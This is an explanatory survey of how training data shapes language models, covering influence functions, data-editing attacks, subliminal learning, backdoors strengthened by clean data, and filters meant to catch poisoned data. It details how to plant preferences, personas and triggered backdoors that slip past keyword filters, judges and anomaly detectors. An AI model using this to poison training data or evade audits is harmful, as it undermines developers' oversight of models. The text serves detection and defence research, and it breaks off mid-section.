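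For a language model with 7 billion parameters, $H$ would have about $5 \times 10^{19}$ entries, too many to store or invert. Researchers instead use approximations such as EK-FAC, which handles each layer separately and assumes a simple structure within it. They disagree about how well these approximations predict the results of retraining at this size, and the experiments below give some reason for doubt.

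On small models, influence scores can trace a wrong prediction to the training examples responsible for it. Koh and Liang took hospital records for about 20,000 diabetic patients and removed most of the children under 10, leaving four, of whom three had been readmitted to hospital. The trained model then made wrong predictions for many other children. When Koh and Liang computed influence scores for one of these mistakes, the four children in the training data ranked highest, each 30 to 40 times as influential as the next patient. Looking at the model's parameters would not have helped, because 14 of its 127 features had a larger coefficient than the one for being a child. The method found an accidental kind of bias in the data, but only after someone had noticed a wrong prediction.

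Koh and Liang also used the formula to attack a network that distinguished dogs from fish and got 591 of 600 test images right. For each of those 591 images, they tried to flip the network's answer by editing training images, with changes too small for an ordinary 8-bit image file to record. Editing one of the 1,800 training images flipped 57% of the answers, and editing two flipped 77%. The best images to edit were ambiguous ones, such as a picture containing both a dog and a fish. The setting made the attack easier, because they retrained only the network's last layer and made a different edited dataset for each test image. The edits also changed the network's internal features much more than the pixels, so a defender who examined those features might have caught them.

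### Editing images with Infusion

Rosser, Kirk and colleagues (2026) extended this idea in *Infusion* by retraining whole networks and trying it on text. They used influence estimates to choose existing training examples and alter them in the direction that should make a target output more likely, then repeated the last part of training with the edited data. The attacker needs access to a similar model and to data like the real training data, but never writes an example of the target behaviour.

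Their first test used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes such as "automobile" and "ship". They edited 100 of 45,000 training images, or 0.2%, to make a small network put one test image in a chosen class. They did this 2,000 times, pairing 200 test images with each of the ten classes. The probability of the chosen class rose every time, by 23 percentage points on average, and the share of runs in which it was the network's top prediction rose from 10% to 37%.

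The 10% arises because the team tried every class for every image, so in one run in ten the target was the class the network already predicted. The prediction could change in the other 1,800 runs, and it did in 547 of them (30%).

The paper also reports an average log-odds shift of 5.14, with a standard deviation of 1.80. The rise in percentage points was far less consistent, with a standard deviation larger than its average. As with the invented traits in the previous section, similar shifts in log-odds can produce very different changes in percentage points. If the shift refers to the log-odds of the target class, an average shift would raise a class from 1% to 63%, but one at 0.01% only to 1.7%.

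In a smaller comparison, random noise of the same size had almost no effect, so the direction of the edits matters. Editing 100 images also worked better than replacing one training image with a wrongly labelled copy of the test image. Replacing 100 images with such copies worked better still, but 100 identical photographs of a car labelled "ship" are easy to spot.

Edits made for one type of network sometimes worked on another, though the effect was weaker and depended on which network the edits came from. An attacker who can't access the target model might therefore sometimes be able to use a public one to make the edits.

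### Ciphers, and what counts as amplification

The second test is the main evidence for the claim that such edits work best on behaviour the model has already learned. It uses a Caesar cipher, which moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet, so "abba" with a shift of 1 becomes "bccb". Rosser and colleagues trained a small transformer (the type of network behind modern language models) to encrypt text with whatever shift the prompt requested. They then edited training examples to make the model use a different shift, trying every pair of requested and target shifts for a 26-letter and a 29-letter alphabet.

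The edits rarely changed the model's answers. In one case, the prompt specified a shift of 16 and the attack was meant to produce a shift of 9. The edits raised the odds of the shift-9 answer relative to the correct one about ninefold, more than for any other wrong shift, but the model gave the correct answer such a high probability that this made no practical difference.

The model's initial loss on the target shift correlated with how much that loss changed, with a correlation of 0.36 for the 26-letter alphabet and 0.65 for the 29-letter one. Rosser and colleagues conclude that the attack is most successful at amplifying patterns the model has already learned.

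The proposed mechanism is based on how networks trained on this kind of arithmetic often represent letters as points on circles and shifts as rotations. With 26 letters, one of the possible circles only separates odd-numbered letters from even-numbered ones, so two shifts that differ by an even number look identical on it. With 29 letters, a prime number, any two different shifts look different on every circle. As this mechanism would predict, the attack worked better on 26 letters when the two shifts differed by an even number, and it worked worse overall on 29.

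The correlations are weaker support than they might seem. Squaring them shows that starting loss accounts for about 42% of the variation in the 29-letter alphabet, where the attack did worse, and 13% in the other. If the attack succeeded by building on existing patterns, one might expect the relationship to be strongest where the attack succeeded most.

The direction of the correlation matters too. If the loss fell most where it started lowest, the edits helped answers to which the model already gave some probability, which is the authors' reading. If it instead fell most where it started highest, the correlation would only show that a higher loss has more room to fall. The paper doesn't state the direction, but its "targeting score" fits the first reading. The 1,517 runs must also include 55 in which the target was the shift the prompt asked for, since $26^2 + 29^2 = 1{,}517$. The loss in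 those runs starts near zero and can barely fall, and a few dozen extreme points can noticeably change a correlation.

The model's confidence is an alternative explanation that is harder to rule out. Suppose the model is less certain about some prompts than others. On the uncertain ones, every wrong shift starts with a lower loss, and the answers are easier to change. Starting loss and ease of change would then be correlated even if the edits had nothing to do with any existing tendency towards the target shift. Rosser and colleagues report that the attack is less effective against confident models. Shift 9 gained more than the other wrong shifts, which shows that the edits were aimed successfully, but not that shift 9 was a good target because the model already leaned towards it. A better test would compare target shifts with different starting losses on prompts where the model is equally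 sure of the correct answer.

A learned pattern also differs from a tendency. Amplification, as defined earlier, requires a behaviour that the original model shows at a measurable rate. A cipher model that is nearly certain of the right shift would almost never use the wrong one, before or after the attack, however many answers an auditor sampled. The way the network does arithmetic makes the evenly spaced shifts easier to confuse, which an auditor could discover by studying its internals but probably not by reading its outputs. The cipher results still suggest that edits work better when they fit the model's structure. Amplification is therefore a plausible use for them, though the results don't show that it is the main one.

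### Editing stories

The third test comes closest to ordinary language models. Rosser and colleagues trained a model with 8 million parameters on TinyStories, a collection of about two million simple children's stories. They then changed words in 100 stories to try to make the model favour one animal where another belonged, for example "cat" instead of "bee".

In most of the 90 pairs of different animals, the balance moved from the original animal towards the target. The target also gained significantly more than the eight other animals, so the edits favored the target specifically. But the effect was small. On average, the target overtook the original at about 0.1% of the positions where the original belonged.

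To make the model say "cat" in place of "bee", the method edited a story about a birdcage by removing several mentions of cats and adding mentions of bees and a hive. Someone who suspected that the data promoted cats and searched for them would have found fewer than before the edit. However, the edited story began "Once upon a stern there one a", which a filter for garbled text would probably flag. The edits changed about a tenth of the words in each story, so they were much more noticeable than the invisible changes to the photographs.

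The ciphers avoided this problem in an unrealistic way. A language model first turns each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. In the cipher test, the team altered the embeddings directly during retraining, which someone who can only submit text could not do. A slightly altered embedding may not match any word.

All the models are tiny by current standards. Each test repeated only the end of the original training, and none fine-tuned a finished model on a new dataset. When the team retrained the image network for longer, the edits had less effect, because the estimates describe small changes to a model that has nearly finished training. Rosser and colleagues say there isn't good evidence that the current attacks would survive full pretraining or later fine-tuning.

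Fine-tuning is usually short and starts from a trained model, so the fading might matter less there. But that is a guess, and the results so far give more reason to worry about edited photographs than edited text.

### Rewriting answers in fine-tuning data

In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four open models with between 1 and 7 billion parameters, using 64,000 prompts and responses for each. The main behaviour they studied was abstention, declining to answer a question that has no reliable answer, such as how long it will be before AI takes over the world.

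They used 300 such questions, paired with suitable refusals, to define the measurement $f$, and computed an influence score for every training example with EK-FAC. They then selected the 1,600 examples with the highest scores, which should encourage abstention, and the 1,600 with the lowest, which should discourage it. In one low-scoring example, the question is whether two pieces of music are similar, and the response describes vague similarities when it could have abstained.

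They tried four changes on each group: deleting the examples, doubling their weight, replacing the responses with refusals, and replacing them with statements of willingness to help. They made the same changes to randomly chosen examples. Each time, they retrained the models from the same starting point with the data in the same order.

Deleting or upweighting training examples had weak effects, sometimes in the wrong direction. Removing examples that supposedly discouraged abstention did not reliably increase it, and trying different weights didn't help either. Rewriting the responses in the same examples worked much better. The table shows how often each model abstained on unanswerable questions after the team rewrote 1,600 responses as refusals.

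| Model | No changes | Random examples | Highest scores | Lowest scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B | 35.4% | 38.5% | 43.0% | 49.0% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 47.5% | 47.6% | 56.1% | 63.2% |
| Gemma3-4B | 42.0% | 47.5% | 62.8% | 49.3% |
| OLMo2-7B | 46.9% | 50.2% | 59.7% | 63.3% |

Rewriting the chosen examples worked better than rewriting random ones in every model, though only slightly better for the lowest-scoring group in Gemma. Replacing the responses with ones that expressed willingness to help reduced abstention. Rewriting more examples generally had a larger effect, but deleting or upweighting more examples did not.

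Some of the increase in abstention was excess caution. In the Qwen run with the most abstention, the share of abstentions that were appropriate fell from 75% to 64%. But the increase was concentrated in the kinds of unanswerable question that the team had used to compute the scores, so the models weren't just refusing everything more often.

Luo and colleagues repeated the test on OLMo2-7B with refusals of harmful requests. On HarmBench, a set of such requests, the model's safety score started at 0.84. Rewriting responses to express willingness lowered it to 0.42 for the highest-scoring examples, 0.58 for the lowest-scoring and 0.63 for random ones. Deleting the examples instead left it above 0.80 in all three cases. On another set, WildJailbreak, the score started at 0.79, and rewriting lowered it to 0.33 for the highest-scoring examples, 0.47 for the lowest-scoring and 0.35 for random ones.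 For this behaviour, rewriting 1,600 responses seems to have mattered more than which responses were rewritten.

These edits are also much less subtle than Infusion's. The new responses came from lists of stock phrases, such as "Absolutely, I am fully ready to comply with your request," which would look out of place as the answer to a question about music. The study shows that editing existing examples can have a large effect, but not that hidden edits would have as large an effect.

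### What this means for finding suspicious data

The simplest way to use influence scores for detection is to compute them for an unwanted behaviour, remove the highest-scoring examples and retrain. Luo and colleagues' results suggest that this often won't work. In *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee similarly found that, for several broad habits of OLMo 3 7B, removing high-scoring examples rarely did better than removing random ones. The main exception was refusal. In Luo and colleagues' test, deleting examples barely affected refusal, but they removed only 2.5% of the data, compared with 10% or 25% in Rosser and Lee's.

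The taxi example shows that a score can fail as a guide to deletion and still help find places to edit. A score can also miss the best place to edit, since ride C had the greatest potential but a score of zero. In the language models, scores and editing potential overlapped to some extent. Both ends of the ranking were good places to rewrite, and on OLMo2-1B, ranking examples by absolute score worked about as well as using the sign. A checker with limited time might therefore start with the examples that have large scores in either direction and, if an older copy of the dataset exists, see whether anyone has changed them.

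Rewriting an example also changes its influence score. When Luo and colleagues replaced the original responses with refusals and scored the new versions, the scores moved sharply towards encouraging abstention, and examples that had seemed to discourage it now seemed to encourage it. An influence score might therefore expose an altered example if the checker already knows which behaviour to measure. Every score here depended on choosing $f$ first, so it can't guide someone who doesn't know whether to look for flattery, politics or mentions of goblins.

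Computing the scores takes a lot of compute for large models, but the ranking from OLMo2-1B was still better than random selection when Luo and colleagues used it to choose examples for the other three models. A defender could therefore score the data with a small model, and so could an attacker who has no access to the large one.

Influence functions also score each example as if the rest of the data stayed the same, so the predicted effects of several edits add up, but real effects can depend on the combination. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found that a small set of poisoned examples could fail to plant a backdoor alone but plant one reliably when mixed with clean examples of the same task and format. Experiments with a toy model suggested that the poisoned examples alone left it unclear which feature of the prompt went with the bad behaviour, and that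 adding the clean ones made it clear that the feature was the trigger. A checker who judged the examples one at a time could easily underestimate their combined effect.

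## Why examples that look harmless can shift a model together

The edited stories and rewritten answers in the previous section left traces that a careful reader might notice, such as a garbled sentence or a misplaced stock phrase. Sometimes the training data contains no visible traces. In the best-known case, called subliminal learning, Cloud and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model on lists of numbers, and the model developed a preference for owls.

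### Learning to prefer owls from numbers

The experiment has five steps:

1. Give a chat model a system prompt (instructions that come before the user's message) such as "You love owls." This model is the teacher.
2. Ask the teacher to continue lists of random-looking numbers.
3. Throw away every answer that contains anything except numbers in the requested format.
4. Fine-tune the student, a copy of the same model without the system prompt, on the remaining lists.
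5. Ask the student for its favourite animal.

Shetty and colleagues summarise the result by saying that the student becomes significantly more likely to answer "owl", although its training data contains no mention of owls.

In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, using 10,000 lists per dataset. They asked each student 50 questions about animals, 100 times each. The original model named wolves in 8.9% of its answers. After training on lists from a wolf-loving teacher, the student named them in 50.4%, with the best settings they tried under Qwen's default system prompt. The training therefore amplified a tendency the original model already had.

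The effect doesn't always appear. In the same experiments, the researchers found no effect for dolphins or when they used Llama 3.1 as the model. The effect also depends on the system prompt. The student that named wolves 50.4% of the time did so only 12.9% of the time when the researchers left out the system prompt it had seen in training. An auditor who tests a model with a different system prompt from the one in the training data could easily miss the change.

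Nief and colleagues concluded that subliminal learning is a side effect of LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that freezes the original parameters and trains a small add-on. The add-on's rank is the number of independent directions in which it can change each weight matrix. In their tests, subliminal learning was strongest at intermediate ranks and disappeared when they trained all the parameters.

Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, disagree. The earlier comparison used the same learning rate for every rank, and low ranks need a higher one. When they tuned the learning rate separately, the lowest ranks showed the strongest effect. With 25,800 lists from a cat-loving teacher, a rank-1 student named cats 87% of the time, while a student with all its parameters trained did so 3% of the time. With 500,000 lists, full fine-tuning transferred the preference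 strongly too. (They report each student at the learning rate that gave the most transfer, so these figures describe something close to the worst case.)

Repeating a small dataset didn't have the same effect as adding new lists. Even after 40 passes over 10,000 lists, the higher-rank students stayed below the level that others reached after two passes over 25,800. Penalties that keep the parameters close to their original values made the transfer stronger, although one might expect them to protect a model. The same dataset can therefore be nearly harmless under one training setup and strongly shift a model under another, so nobody can be sure it is safe without knowing how someone will train on it.

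### Does the student have to be a copy of the teacher?

Cloud and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, training on a teacher's outputs moves a student with the same starting parameters towards the teacher, whatever the outputs are about. They also found no transfer between models that started from different random parameters. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) offers an intuitive reason for this lack of transfer. If the link between owls and certain numbers is an accident of one network's random starting point, a network with a different starting point won't share it.

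Later evidence suggests that a shared starting point helps a great deal but isn't necessary. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) trained thousands of small students on number lists from teachers that were related to them in different ways. They compared each student with controls trained on lists from an unbiased model. The table shows how many students gave the target animal a higher probability than every control, and how much that probability typically rose in those students.

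| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise among them |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting parameters, different order of pretraining data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting parameters and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

All four rates are far above chance, but the typical effect shrinks from one any user would notice to one that takes a careful experiment to find. The strongest transfer between different Pythia models also tended to come after long training that made the students worse at language overall. For animal preferences carried by numbers, fine-tuning on outputs from another company's model is probably much less risky than fine-tuning on outputs from a copy of the same model.

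Tang and colleagues also looked for the signal in the data. They counted how often each number came first in the biased teacher's lists, then made new lists by drawing numbers at random with those frequencies. In Pythia, these lists preserved 40% to 92% of the transfer. In OLMo they preserved only 5% to 36%, and earlier work on larger chat models found that shuffling the numbers nearly destroyed the effect, so how much of the signal lies in the frequencies depends on the model. In Pythia, at least, much of it is a slight excess of some numbers over others, which can't be seen in a single list.

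### A system prompt as a direction

Shetty and colleagues have a more general explanation, which also covers ordinary text. It starts from an observation about how system prompts change a model's probabilities. For a system prompt $s$, a user's prompt $x$ and a response $y$,

$$\log \pi(y \mid s, x) \approx \langle \psi(s), \phi(x, y) \rangle$$

Here $\psi(s)$ is a list of numbers that represents the system prompt, $\phi(x, y)$ is a list of the same length that represents the prompt and response, and the angle brackets mean multiplying the matching entries and adding up the results. Lists of about 10,000 numbers capture much of a real model's behaviour, and 10,000 is very small compared with the number of possible system prompts and responses.

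Now compare a model that has an owl-loving system prompt with the same model when it has none, written $\varnothing$. The difference is a direction, $v = \psi(s) - \psi(\varnothing)$, and

$$\log \pi(y \mid s, x) - \log \pi(y \mid x) \approx \langle v, \phi(x, y) \rangle$$

We can measure the left side by running the model twice. It is large for "I really love owls." For a paragraph about mortgages it will be small, but almost never exactly zero, because the system prompt slightly changes the probability of nearly any text.

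This explains the number lists, which the teacher wrote with the system prompt in place. Averaged over responses that a model samples with a system prompt, the left side equals the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. It is never negative, and is zero only when the distributions are identical. So if the prompt affects the numbers, the lists lean towards owls on average, even if many individual lists lean the other way.

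Shetty and colleagues assume that fine-tuning leaves $\phi$ roughly unchanged and mostly moves $\psi(\varnothing)$, the model's default state. Each training example pulls the default towards its own $\phi$. If the examples lean towards $v$ on average, the default moves towards $v$, and the model starts to behave as though someone had given it the system prompt.

Experiments on models' activations are consistent with this explanation. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports that removing a single direction from the teacher's activations while it wrote the numbers eliminated nearly all of the effect. Adding that direction to a model with no system prompt was enough to make it produce numbers that passed on the trait.

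### Selecting from ordinary preference data

If almost every example leans slightly towards or away from owls, nobody needs a teacher to write special data. It should be enough to pick the right examples from an existing dataset. Shetty and colleagues tested this with logit-linear selection, which works on the preference pairs used in DPO. The score of a pair with preferred response $y^+$ and rejected response $y^-$ is

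$$w = \left[\log \frac{\pi(y^+ \mid s, x)}{\pi(y^- \mid s, x)}\right] - \left[\log \frac{\pi(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi(y^- \mid x)}\right]$$

Suppose two answers about budgeting have log probabilities of −40 and −42 without the owl prompt, and −41 and −44 with it. The prompt makes both answers less likely, but the gap between them grows from 2 to 3, so the pair scores 1. DPO trains on that gap, so this pair pushes the model slightly in the owl direction, although neither answer is about owls. The method divides each score by the length of the two responses and keeps the pairs with the highest positive scores.

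Preference pairs that look harmless are more prone to shifting a model together than SFT examples are. Shetty and colleagues note that SFT datasets are often less diverse, and that their examples already lean strongly towards what the dataset is meant to teach.

The researchers also proved that if the scoring model is the same as the student before training, and the assumptions above hold, then training on the selected pairs changes the student's preferences in a way that correlates with the change the system prompt would have made. In tests on OLMo2-1B with ten animals, the correlations were between 0.47 and 0.57. These are clearly not due to chance, but the system prompt's effect accounts for only about a quarter to a third of the variation in what training did (the square of the correlations). When a different model, Qwen3-8B, did the scoring, the correlations fell to between 0.03 and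 0.14.

All the main experiments used examples selected from tulu2.5, a public preference dataset. In the animal experiments, the team first removed every example that mentioned the target animal. They then asked the trained students ten general questions, on subjects like budgeting, 100 times each. The OLMo2-1B students mentioned the target animal in 29.9% of their answers, compared with 3.2% when Qwen had scored the examples, and the original model almost never mentioned it. A larger student trained on the elephant selection warned its user about "little elephant friends (big unexpected bills)" lurking in the bushes.

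Another experiment used the system prompt "respond only in this language" for ten languages, with every example written in the target language removed. With OLMo2-7B as the scoring model, students based on OLMo2-7B and Qwen3-8B often learned to answer English questions in the target language. Results were unstable when the student's base model differed from the scoring model, and those students often got stuck repeating themselves.

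The most worrying test used the persona of an evil ruler who wants to subordinate humanity. A 1-billion-parameter model selected the data, and three larger models from different families trained on it. When asked how they would handle challenges to their authority as ruler of a kingdom, the trained models gave evil answers about as often as the same models did with the evil system prompt, or more often. But the question encourages role play, each reported rate is the highest reached during that training run, and the system-prompted models sometimes refused, which made their rate easier to match. The test is better evidence that a persona can transfer across models than that the trained models had become dangerous.

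Feng and colleagues independently tried the method on OLMo2-1B with owls and four other preference datasets. It worked in some conditions but not others. In DPO, $\beta$ controls how closely a model is kept to its reference copy. On one dataset, the students barely changed when $\beta$ was 0.02 but changed much more at 0.16.

The experiments show that the selected data gets past a filter for the word "owl", but they don't rule out that a reader could have spotted a theme. Some of the selected pairs may have been about forests, feathers or staying up late, and a reader who already suspected owls might have noticed.

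### How small pushes add up

Thousands of barely relevant examples can together shift a model because their small effects add up. We can treat each training example as an arrow that moves the model a little. Suppose there are 10,000 arrows, each with a component of 0.01 along the trait and an independent random part of length 1.

The components along the trait all point the same way, so they add up to $10{,}000 \times 0.01 = 100$. The random parts point in all sorts of directions and mostly cancel. In a space with many dimensions, the length of their sum grows only with the square root of their number, so it is about $\sqrt{10{,}000} = 100$. The cosine between the total and the trait is therefore

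$$\frac{100}{\sqrt{100^2 + 100^2}} \approx 0.71$$

compared with 0.01 for each example alone. With other numbers of examples, the same calculation gives:

| Examples | Push along the trait | Random part | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 100 | 1 | 10 | 0.10 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 32 | 0.30 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 100 | 0.71 |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 316 | 0.95 |

This fits Feng and colleagues' finding that adding new lists strengthens the effect, while repeating existing ones is a poor substitute. Repeating an example also repeats its random part, so the random parts add up instead of canceling out.

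Real examples aren't independent. They share a format, a topic and a style, and the model learns those too, which lowers the cosine without weakening the push along the trait. The total push along the trait matters most, and the cosine only describes how much of the change that push makes up.

*Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) measured something similar in real models. For 30 students trained on number lists, the average cosine between the student's change and the effect of its teacher's system prompt (the teacher's direction) was 0.63. The students had moved 26% of the way along that direction. However, the six teachers' directions were nearly the same, with cosines of at least 0.88 between them, so most of the 0.63 can't be specific to any one trait. After the researchers subtracted what the teachers had in common, a smaller trait-specific alignment remained. The cosine was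 0.31 with the student's own teacher and −0.15 with the others.

### When clean data strengthens poisoned data

Adding up the effects of individual examples, as we have so far, assumes that each example has the same effect whatever else is in the dataset. Clarke and colleagues' backdoor experiments from November 2026, mentioned in the previous section, show that this assumption can be badly wrong. They used number lists from a teacher model instructed to answer in German, all with prompts that mentioned a user called Michael. Qwen3-8B trained on 5,000 of these lists never answered ordinary questions in German. When they added 100,000 clean lists unrelated to German or Michael to the training data, the model answered in German 72% of the time if the prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise.

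Training on the 5,000 poisoned lists alone for the same number of steps produced no German, so longer training wasn't the cause. The effect also appeared with other kinds of data. Adding clean examples to a dataset of old-fashioned bird names raised the share of answers in the style of a 19th-century person from 8.1% to 71.9%. In a small network that classifies handwritten digits, adding clean examples raised a backdoor's success rate from 9.8% to 60.5%.

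Clean examples help because they show which feature of the prompt goes with the trait. Without them, training links the German lean to the number task instead of the name, because training tends to make small changes to the model and the task makes up far more of each example than a single name does. A link to the task has no effect when Michael asks about the weather. Clean examples prevent that link because they have the same task but no German lean.

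Clarke and colleagues turned this into a small regression model. With $n_p$ poisoned examples and $n_c$ clean ones of the same kind, the share of the trait that shows up when the name appears in an ordinary question is

$$L = \frac{1}{1 + \dfrac{c}{n_p} + \dfrac{c}{a + n_c}}$$

where $a$ and $c$ describe how strongly training resists linking the trait to the task and to the name. With their illustrative values of 50 and 1,500, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give 3%, and adding 100,000 clean ones gives 76%. The researchers chose those values to illustrate the effect, so the match with the measured 72% isn't evidence. The formula also can't explain why another model, Gemma-3-4b-it, learned the German trait from poisoned lists alone once there were about 50,000 of them.

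This result is about backdoors. When the team removed the names, the German answers disappeared in all nine settings they tried. Without a trigger, clean data may weaken the effect, as one would expect. Clarke and colleagues cite earlier work in which taking a quarter of the lists from an unbiased teacher nearly eliminated subliminal learning, while Souly and colleagues found that clean data made little difference either way. One of the new experiments strengthened a tendency the original model already had. After training on examples of a model gaming its own grading, the model gave harmful answers 6.7% of the time under a matching system prompt, up from 4.3% originally. Adding clean data raised the rate to 15.7%.

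Auditors can test a suspicious batch more safely by training one model on the full mixture and another on the mixture without the batch, then comparing the two. The poisoned data here would have passed a test that trained a small model on the batch alone. A company that bought data from two suppliers and tested each delivery separately could approve both and still end up with a backdoor.

### Filters that look at one example at a time

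Most practical screening still scores individual examples and removes the ones that score badly.

**Keyword filters** remove examples that contain certain words. They are fast and easy to understand, and after OpenAI learned about the goblins, it used one to remove them from its training data. Keyword filters catch nothing in subliminal data because the experimenters have already removed everything a keyword could match. The number lists are an extreme case because they contain no words.

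**Language-model judges** read each example and decide whether it looks harmful or biased. They can catch meanings that a list of words would miss, but somebody has to tell them what counts as a problem. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov and colleagues, 2026), discussed by Feng and colleagues, found that poisoned data can survive defences applied to the data itself. Follow-up work found that both judges and people could often spot subtle traces of the preference the data was meant to instil. Judges are therefore more useful than the original result suggested, though this finding doesn't establish how reliably they detect such data.

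Anomaly detectors learn what typical examples look like and flag the ones that differ most. In *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, Furukawa and Oprea (2026) tried several of them on poisoned examples that made a model more likely to leak other people's training questions. The best had an F1 score of 0.378 and missed most of the poisoned examples. F1 combines the share of poisoned examples that a filter catches with the share of its flags that are correct, and a perfect filter scores 1. With 100 poisoned examples in the data, a filter that flagged 100 items and was right about 38 of them would score about the same.

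**Activation clustering** trains a model on the suspect data, records its internal activations for each example, and uses them to sort the examples into two groups. If the model arrives at its answers differently for poisoned examples, such as by responding to a trigger, those examples should end up in their own group.

The **spectral signatures** method also uses the model's internal representations. It subtracts their average, finds the direction in which the examples vary most, and flags the examples that lie furthest along it. A small group of examples with the same trigger can create such a direction, because the trigger makes them resemble each other and differ from the other examples.

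Earlier studies had some success with both methods against triggers in code. Improta (2025), in *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators*, tested them without triggers, by replacing secure code in the training data with insecure code that did the same job. In three small code-writing models, neither method could separate the poisoned examples from the clean ones. A tool that scans code for known security flaws also did poorly, missing some insecure examples and flagging secure ones. A security expert could see the harm in each poisoned example, so filters can fail even when the harm is visible in single examples.

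Spectral signatures and clustering also struggle with amplified traits, because both methods look for a minority of examples that differ from the rest. If every example in a dataset leans slightly towards flattery, the lean is part of the average, which spectral signatures subtract at the start, and clustering has no second group to find. In the subliminal experiments, the whole dataset came from the same biased source.

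### Can inspecting examples separately ever be enough?

The case against it runs as follows:

1. A filter that inspects examples separately keeps or discards each one because of what that example contains.
2. What a model learns depends on all the examples together.
3. Examples that each push a model very slightly towards a trait can look just like clean ones and still push it a long way together.
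4. To remove enough of them, the filter would have to discard a great deal of clean data.
5. So no such filter can guarantee that a dataset is safe.

The first premise is nearly a definition, but it doesn't cover some methods. Clustering and spectral signatures compare examples with each other, and Wan and colleagues' loss filter used a model trained on the whole dataset, so the argument doesn't rule these out, although the test results are discouraging. The subliminal and dilution experiments support the second premise well.

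The third premise fails for crude poison. If 100 examples must shift the model as far along the trait as the 10,000 above, each needs a component of 1 along the trait, which is as large as its entire random part. Such an example has a cosine of 0.71 with the trait on its own, so it should stand out to any method that measures the right quantity. This is roughly why Wan and colleagues' loss filter did far better than chance on mislabelled reviews.

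Examples that push a model strongly can still look harmless to a reader. The correctly labelled James Bond sentences from the first section looked innocent, but a small number of them did a lot of damage. A filter that measures each example's effect on the model can therefore flag text that a person would consider harmless.

The fourth premise depends on what the auditor knows. Suppose the auditor knows the trait's exact direction in a space of 10,000 dimensions, as in Shetty and colleagues' account. A random arrow of length 1 has a component of about 0.01, positive or negative, along any given direction. If each example is scored by its component along the trait direction, clean examples average about 0 and poisoned ones about 0.01. Both groups have a standard deviation of 0.01, so they overlap heavily, and a threshold that discards 5% of the clean examples catches only 26% of the poisoned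 ones.

But those are the poisoned examples that push hardest, and removing them cuts the poison's total push by 58%. Filtering examples one by one could be worthwhile for someone who can name the trait and has a good trait direction to score with, even though it misses most of the poisoned examples. Real filtering may well do worse than this idealised sum, since Luo and colleagues and Rosser and Lee both found that removing high-scoring examples often achieved little.

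An auditor who can't name the trait doesn't know which direction to score examples along, and in 10,000 dimensions every example scores highly on some direction. But the average score of 10,000 poisoned examples along the right direction would be about 100 standard errors above zero, so a method that measured the dataset's collective influence would have far more evidence than someone reading the examples one at a time.

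## Scoring data for a trait named in advance

An auditor who knows which trait to look for can score a dataset for it. Some methods need only a description of the trait, while others need a set of test questions or at least one bad answer from a model already trained on the data.

### From a description to a direction

In *Persona Vectors*, Chen and colleagues (2025) start with a short description, such as "flatters users and agrees with whatever they believe", and turn it into a trait direction. Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, use the same basic recipe:

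1. Write a system prompt that tells the model to show the trait, and another that tells it not to.
2. Write questions that give the trait a chance to appear. For evil, one asks what to do with a neighbour's lost wallet full of cash.
3. Have the model answer under both kinds of system prompt.
4. Average the model's activations at one layer over the tokens of each answer.
5. Subtract the average for the answers without the trait from the average for the answers with it.

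Moskvoretskii and colleagues used the same subtraction, but with good and evil characters instead of system prompts. All of this uses only the original model, so the auditor can do it before any fine-tuning and without an example of bad data.

### The projection difference

The next step is to measure how far the training responses lie along that direction. A raw measurement would be misleading because the topic affects it too. Answers about people's poems may lie further along a flattery direction than answers about mortgages, whoever wrote them. Chen and colleagues therefore have the original model answer each training prompt itself, and measure the gap:

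$$\Delta P = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \left[h(x_i, y_i) - h(x_i, y_i')\right] \cdot \hat{v}$$

Here $h$ is the averaged activation from step 4, $y_i$ is the training response to prompt $x_i$, $y_i'$ is the original model's own answer, and $\hat v$ is the trait direction scaled to length 1. The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. $\Delta P$ is called the projection difference.

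Suppose activations have only two entries and the flattery direction is $(0.6, 0.8)$. A dataset has two examples:

| Prompt | Training response | Projection | Model's own answer | Projection | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Is my poem any good?" | (5, 5) | 7.0 | (3, 4) | 5.0 | 2.0 |
| "How do mortgages work?" | (1, 2) | 2.2 | (3, 0.5) | 2.2 | 0 |

The projection difference is 1.0, the average of the last column. The two mortgage answers have quite different activations, but the difference is unrelated to flattery, so that example adds nothing.

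Xiao and Aranguri (2026), in *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, describe Chen and colleagues' results as "strong correlations" between how training data projects onto trait directions and how the model's behaviour changes. *Concept Influence* (2026) credits the same work with showing that trait directions can identify data that will give a model a particular persona, and reports that combining these directions with influence scores improves accuracy. A strong correlation lets an auditor rank datasets by risk, but to set a threshold for rejecting one, the auditor would still have to fine-tune on some datasets and observe how the model's behaviour changes.

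The score also can't account for the training method. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that the same insecure code moved a 32-billion-parameter model along a persona direction under LoRA, but not when the researchers trained all the parameters. A score computed from the original model and the data would be the same in both cases.

### Traits that are hard to extract

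In their July 2026 audit, Zeng and colleagues tried to extract directions for 53 traits in two open models, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. The traits included sycophancy, a clinician's empathy and an AI agent's resourcefulness. To test each direction, they added it to the activations at increasing strengths while a judge model scored the answers for the trait from 0 to 100. They then sorted the traits into three groups:

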